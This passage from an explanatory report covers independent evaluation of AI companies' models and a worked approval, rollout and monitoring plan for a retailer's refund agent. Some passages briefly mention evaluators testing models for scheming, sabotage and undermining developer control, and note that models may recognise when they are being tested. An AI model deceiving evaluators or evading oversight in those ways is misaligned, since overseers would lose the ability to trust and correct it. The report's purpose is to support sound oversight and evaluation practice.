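The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies but can't make binding rules, is more concerned with risks that no single bank can see. Its 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* warns about dependence on a few suppliers and about firms behaving alike because they use similar models. If ten banks ran their dispute agents on the same language model, one bad update could disrupt all ten, even if each bank's validators had reasonably approved their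 own agent.

### Who decides on a release at an AI company

The major AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they test for severe dangers, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and who decides what to do about the results. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, so at both companies the decision is made by people who run a business that gains from a release.

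OpenAI also has a check above its executives. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require extra safety measures or halt a release, under agreements the company reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

A company usually publishes a system card with a major release, reporting the results of its own safety tests and often some from outsiders. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that the US and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs helped it check for key risks. Outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outsiders examined in GPT-5, including deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research reports in *Scheming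 research* that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier models.

These tests cover the model's most dangerous abilities and tendencies, so they don't show whether the retailer's refund agent, as configured, follows its refund policy. A good system card is useful background, but it can't replace the retailer's own validation.

System cards also miss dangers that arise before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model is too late, because the company's staff may have been using it for months. A badly behaved agent could do damage inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't assess by querying the model. The final check is even less informative if the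 model can recognise that it is being tested.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The assessment covered a fixed month and was not tied to any product launch.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

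In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all of its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that evidence and publish their own reasoned conclusions.

The journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator, company computers, a place to work and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. They can't see customer data or confidential legal advice, and they normally can't see the design of the models, because they also work with Anthropic's competitors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of confidential information and has the final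 say on what counts, but METR may say publicly how much access it really had.

A review that METR published on 20 October shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misbehaviour. METR agreed, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. This criticism is serious because a test that rarely detects danger provides little reassurance when it finds none. METR had agreed to the review under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

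The next assessment was harder for readers to check. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. It had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

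The hidden evidence mattered for judging whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Without access to the private version, METR would have had much less reason to question the public one.

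### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each assessor gets only the access that OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed project.

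Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether the models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, and it has a preliminary agreement to test the systems that monitor the models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

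The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks of access from early December and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on any requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be cut from the report. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the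 full report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to it.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at a group called Nightingale think Apollo may therefore be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the project. Explaining them should at least stop readers from assuming that evaluators who found no problem were able to look everywhere.

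### How independent are the evaluators?

| | Bank validators | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | US and British government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, its data and documents; less for a vendor's model | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team, with a few exclusions | Agreed material for each project | Some models before release; full terms not public |
| Timing | Before use, after major changes and in later reviews | Ongoing | Fixed projects, such as six weeks or four months | Often shortly before a release |
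| Payment | From the bank | METR's own funds, under discussion | None for Transluce; unclear for the others | From taxpayers |
| Power to delay | Can restrict a model's use | None announced | None of their own; Transluce can go to a committee that can halt a release | None |
| Right to publish | No; reports not public | Yes, without Anthropic's approval | Yes, but for Transluce only on released models | Some reports; many results not public |
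| Redaction | Does not arise | By Anthropic, in set categories that it interprets | By OpenAI, for confidential information | Rules not public |

Bank validators are the least independent in terms of employment, because the bank pays them and can promote or dismiss them. But they have the most power, because they can restrict a model they think is unsafe. Outside evaluators at AI companies are more independent in that respect. They can embarrass a company publicly, but they can't make it change a model.

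Payment is the most obvious threat to an outsider's independence. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it for money. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from governments or a fund with many contributors, but neither source exists yet. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and is too large to depend on one client, though the team that does the evaluations might depend heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

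An evaluator can be too close to the companies it evaluates even if it takes no money from them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office with some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

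METR has disagreed with Anthropic on important points in its published reviews, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly right. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, and an examiner who finds unsafe practices has the backing of a government agency with legal powers.

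The amount of work also limits who can do these reviews. To review a single part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the biosecurity group SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. METR asked over two dozen questions and read five passages missing from the public report for one of its earlier reviews, described in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A company that releases a new model every few months could easily outpace a small team working at this depth.

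### Should outsiders be able to stop a release?

The argument for giving evaluators a veto is that companies can ignore advice. JPMorgan's reviewers documented the flaws in the London Whale's risk model, and the bank used it anyway. An AI company under pressure from competitors could also ignore an evaluator's warning. Publishing the warning is supposed to deter this, but it works only if readers can judge the warning, which they can't do if the company has removed the main evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration has a veto, so a drug company that disagrees with the agency's reading of a trial can't overrule it.

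The main argument against a veto is that evaluators don't yet know how to use one well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and training may have taught the models to do well on the available tests. A veto would therefore rest on the private judgement of a few people. Cotra would rather companies publish much more of the evidence, so that many researchers could examine it and develop real standards.

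Mistaken vetoes would also be common unless the tests were very accurate. If an evaluator's tests wrongly flagged one safe model in ten, and a company released eight safe models a year, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a year would be 57%. The evaluator could avoid this by raising its standard of proof, but it would miss more of the dangerous models.

A veto over public release would not cover internal use, where Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise. It could also weaken a company's sense of responsibility, since executives could point to the evaluator's approval after an accident. Anthropic insists that embedded evaluators don't reduce its accountability.

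These objections are stronger against a permanent veto than against a short delay. If an evaluator could delay a release for two weeks and take its concerns to the board, a mistaken delay would do the company little harm, and the directors could not later claim that nobody had told them. The Transluce agreement already provides part of this. Transluce's staff can't delay a release themselves, but they can take a concern to a committee that can. The arrangement will have little effect if the committee never uses that power, and much of the record of whether it does may stay private.

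### What the law requires before release

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its pilots as a way to meet its commitments under the same accord. Under this kind of pledge, the companies still choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms.

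The European Union has gone furthest towards making these checks a legal duty. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks. An accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

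The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that decides whether a person gets a loan. Providers will have to show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will assess those systems themselves. The law requires an outside assessor mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need one.

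California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a powerful new model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Its technical standard sets a pass mark of 90% on a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. These questions test the content of answers, not whether an agent acts correctly.

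Probably none of these duties would apply to the retailer's refund agent, because it isn't in a high-risk category and the retailer didn't develop the underlying model. The retailer would still be responsible for the agent's mistakes. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

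## What should a sign-off on an agent contain?

Probably no law specifies which tests the retailer must run or what it must record, so the retailer can build its own approval file, in which each item guards against a particular failure.

### The approval file

Suppose the developers scored 20 configurations on 500 tasks from old tickets, and the best passed 74%. It then passed 71% of 500 tasks that nobody had used before. In 300 further tests on randomly chosen requests, it made no severe error, such as paying a stranger who had taken over a customer's account.

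| Item | Entry for the refund agent | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose and actions | Refunds on ordinary orders; may read orders and pay the original card; may not refuse a refund or change an account | Staff use the agent for warranty claims, which nobody tested |
| Exact configuration | Model version, prompt, tools, retry rules and settings | The agent in use differs from the one tested |
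| Trial ledger | All 20 configurations and their scores | The developers report only the winner |
| Score corrected for selection | 70% to 72%, down from 74% | A lucky score looks like skill |
| Result on unseen tasks | 71%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 75% | The developers tuned the agent to familiar tasks |
| Stress cases | Known scams, a product recall, failed payments | Old tickets contain no such cases |
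| Validator's dissent | Each objection in the validator's own words, with a reply | Managers never hear of a known fault |
| Limits | $30 per refund without approval, $5,000 a day in total | One fault causes a huge loss |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name | Nobody has a duty to act on a warning |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A confirmed severe error, an alarm from monitoring, or six months without renewal | A bad agent stays in use while people argue |

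The sign-off needs more than a version number to identify the configuration. For trading strategies, Benhamou and colleagues recommend a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the strategy's files. Identical files always give the same code, and changing even one word almost certainly changes it. With a fingerprint of the agent's files, anyone could check that the agent in use is the one the validator tested. The fingerprint can't cover a language model on a vendor's computers, so the retailer also needs the vendor to promise notice before changing the model.

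Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests further entries: what the agent is not designed to do, who may start it, and which data and systems it can reach. This access also affects security, because an attacker who tricks the agent can use every tool it has.

The corrected score and the result on unseen tasks can be checked against each other, and here they agree. If the agent had passed only 60% of the unseen tasks, selection could not have explained the drop, and the developers would have had to look for leakage or a difference between the two sets of tickets.

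The London Whale case showed that managers can ignore a written objection, so whoever signs the refund file should reply to each one. If the validator points out that only nine of the 500 tasks involved gifts, the signer could exclude gifts, ask for more tests, or explain why the risk is acceptable.

### What a score of 71% allows

Whether 71% is good enough depends on what the agent does in the other 29% of cases. Suppose its decisions on the 500 unseen tasks were as follows:

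| Agent's decision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the refund | 230 | 20 |
| Refuse the refund | 65 | 35 |
| Hand the case to staff | 60 | 90 |

A wrongful refusal is worse than an unnecessary handover, which takes a few minutes of staff time. The agent was wrong in 35 of its 100 refusals, so it should recommend refusals and leave the decision to an employee.

The agent's payments were wrong 8% of the time, with a 95% interval extending up to 12%. If an employee costs $4 per request and would not have made these mistakes, each payment the agent makes alone saves $4 but could lose the whole refund. At a 12% error rate, the average loss is less than $4 only for refunds below about $33. The retailer could let the agent pay refunds up to $30 alone, have an employee approve those between $30 and $100, and leave larger ones to staff. The evidence doesn't support the $100 limit that the developers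 wanted, because even at the measured 8% error rate, the agent would lose an average of $8 on each $100 refund to save $4.

If 60% of the agent's payments were for $30 or less, and those averaged $18, the agent would settle about 3,000 of every 10,000 requests on its own. That would save $12,000 in staff time and lose about $4,300 in wrongful refunds, assuming small and large refunds have the same error rate.

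The 300 clean tests show only that the rate of severe errors is probably below 1%. Investigating a stolen account and compensating the customer can cost the retailer far more than the refund. If each case cost $400, a rate of 1% would cancel the $4 saving. The retailer therefore needs limits that prevent these errors or reduce the damage. Its payment software could send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and block the agent from accounts whose email or bank details changed in the past month. These limits belong in the payment software because an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

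The daily cap works the same way. At 400 requests a day, the agent would normally pay out about $2,200 on its own, so a cap of $5,000 leaves room for busy days but limits the loss from a fault.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Old tickets can't show how customers will react to the agent, so the retailer should expand the agent's authority in steps and set a pass mark for each step in advance.

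The agent first runs in shadow. It decides each real request, but staff make their own decisions and carry those out. Suppose the retailer checks the first 500 payments the agent proposes and allows at most 47 mistakes. An agent with a 12% error rate would pass about 4% of the time, and one with an 8% error rate almost 90%. This stage would take less than three days and put no money at risk.

Next, the agent talks to customers in 5% of requests, and an employee approves every payment. A program should choose these customers at random, because staff might send the agent the easy cases. The agent can then start paying refunds of up to $30 without approval, first for 5% of requests, then for a quarter, then for all of them. At 5%, it would make only about six such payments a day, so 300 of them would take 50 days.

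### What Utah's prescription pilots can detect

In October 2026, Utah began a similar staged release of an AI system from Nolla Health that can issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily. In the final stage, physicians check a sample each week. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the middle stage covers 500 patients, but Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that it covers the first 500 prescriptions.

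The system treats only adults without severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants permission for 12 months and requires written approval from all parties for any change to the company's plan. The company also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

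In an earlier pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Its stages are larger than the acne pilot's. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review them afterwards for the next 1,000. The table shows what can be learned from each pilot's stages, assuming the acne pilot's second stage ends at the 500th patient.

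| Point in the pilot | Patients reviewed | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors if reviewers find none (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing an error that affects one patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acne, end of first stage | 100 | 2.95% | 10% |
| Acne, end of second stage | 500 | 0.60% | 39% |
| Renewals, end of first stage | 250 | 1.19% | 22% |
| Renewals, end of second stage | 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

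The first 100 patients are enough to expose a system that is often wrong. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If reviewers stopped the pilot at eight disagreements within those 100 patients, they would wrongly stop a system with 96% agreement about 5% of the time and catch one with 90% agreement 79% of the time. But even after 500 patients, they would probably miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000.

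Checking a sample is even slower. In the final stage of the renewal pilot, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the AI renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, physicians checking 5% of them would take ten months on average to find the first error. Pharmacists might notice an error sooner, since they can refer any renewal to a physician.

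These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error. A physician who reviews a prescription the same day can't see a skin reaction that starts a week later. Seeing the AI's choice may also make the physician more likely to agree with it. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot, so the reviewers are not fully independent.

Small samples are easier to justify for acne creams than for Doctronic's list of 192 medicines, which includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. Doctronic's plan lists what physicians will measure, such as how often they agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before the next stage. The state can end the agreement at any time, but a required score would make a poor result harder to overlook.

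### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

A staged release can also fail if nobody checks each stage. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it installed a program badly, not because its trading strategy was bad. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had written new code for it so that Knight could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started that day. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

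Knight installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The staged rollout didn't expose the mistake, because orders for the new scheme didn't arrive until 1 August. The switch then turned on Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it had no working check for when to stop. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

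Knight missed several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At the average rate, the trades would have passed that limit in about a second. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

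The retailer could prevent a similar failure by having software check the agent's fingerprint on every server before that server accepts a request. The payment software should enforce the daily cap without waiting for a person. Staff also need a stop button they can use without asking permission, and they should rehearse going back to the old version.

### Which changes need a new test?

Any change to an agent creates a new configuration, but fully retesting after every edit would soon use up the retailer's unseen tasks. The amount of testing should depend on what the change could affect.

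| Change | Test before use |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model | All tests again, then a shadow run |
| The developers edit the prompt or retry rules | Old and new versions on the same recent requests; all tests if decisions change |
| The agent gets a new tool or new payment software | Every action that uses it, including failed and repeated payments |
| The refund policy changes | Unseen tasks on the new rules |
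| The agent serves new countries or products | Unseen tasks and a shadow run for the new group, then a new sign-off |
| The owner wants a higher limit | New evidence on refunds of that size, then a new sign-off |
| Six months pass with no known change | A new sample of recent requests |

If the old and new prompts lead to the same decision on each of 300 recent requests, the edit probably affects fewer than 1% of requests. Because the agent's decisions can vary between runs even without an edit, the developers should run the old version twice and check whether the new version's decisions differ from the old version's more often than the two old runs differ from each other.

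Some changes happen without anyone at the retailer making them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies three things to monitor: the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves, the versions and data formats of its tools, and its surroundings or workload. According to the paper, turning these signals into rules for retesting is still an unsolved problem, so the rules in the table are a matter of judgement. A vendor's model is especially hard to monitor because its users have limited insight into it and control over it, as *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) notes. The retailer could run the same 50 requests every night and investigate if the decisions suddenly changed.

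Frequent retests raise the chance that at least one gives a wrong result. Suppose a vendor updates its model every month, every update makes the agent slightly too poor to approve, and the retailer's test wrongly passes such an agent 5% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is 46%. In a simulation in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), applying the full 5% error allowance to each of 100 updates led to an alarm or a failed certificate 99% of the time. The remedy is to divide a single allowance among all the tests, as REUSE and PROMOTE do.

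### Monitoring without constant false alarms

After release, staff could check 20 randomly chosen payments a day to see whether the error rate has risen above 12%, the figure behind the $30 limit. If the rate stayed at exactly 12% and they ran an ordinary test at the 5% significance level each week, they would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

An e-process, the betting test that PROMOTE uses, lets them look at the results as often as they like. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is above 12%. Each wrong payment doubles the gambler's money, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.864. At an error rate of 12%, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 0.864, or 1. If the rate were 24% from the start, the gambler would typically reach the 5% boundary of $20 after about 55 checks, or three days.

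This bet is slow to detect a fault that appears later, because a good first month leaves the gambler with almost no money. The monitor can therefore top the gambler up to $1 whenever the money falls below that. But endless top-ups make a false alarm certain eventually, so the retailer has to choose how often it will accept one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay in detecting a change. With a threshold of $5,000, false alarms would be at least 5,000 checks, or 250 days, apart on average. Staff would detect a doubling of the error rate to 24% after about 155 checks, or eight days, but a rise to 15% would take far longer to detect.

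Another model could reduce the staff time needed to check payments. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a small number of human labels with a second model's judgements. In a test on question answering, the method's false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

After an alarm, the owner could keep the agent running and go back to having staff approve every payment until someone finds the cause. But if a severe error is confirmed, the owner should suspend the agent immediately, without waiting for a statistical test.

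### What the sign-off costs

At full scale, the refund agent would save the retailer about $300 a day, so keeping it on 5% of requests for 50 days would cost about $15,000. Without a daily cap, one bad night could cost $50,000, so the delay would be worthwhile if it had more than a 30% chance of preventing such a night. With a cap of $5,000, the delay is much harder to justify, and the retailer could reasonably move to a quarter of requests sooner. Strict limits can therefore replace some of the testing. In medicine, delay can also harm patients, since some of Nolla's users may have no dermatologist nearby.

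Small test sets are a harder problem because each limit depends on only part of the data. Only 150 of the 500 unseen tasks ended in a payment of $30 or less. If 12 of those were wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 13.5%, which is barely low enough to justify a $30 limit.

A signed file can also make people feel safer than they are. In 2011, Knight's staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the SEC's rule, but the staff had mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, the chief executive signed a certificate, relying on a report that eight senior employees had signed. Because of a drafting mistake that he didn't notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

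People can also read too much into a permission. Under Utah's agreement with Nolla, the state's permission "does not constitute an endorsement or approval", yet ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the company had received "regulatory approval". In the same article, the law professor Sara Gerke points out that Utah can waive only its own laws and asks whether the system also needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

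The retailer could reduce this risk by listing on the first page of the file what nobody has tested. For the refund agent, that list would include scams the testers didn't think of, products the retailer doesn't sell yet, and severe errors too rare to appear in 300 tests.
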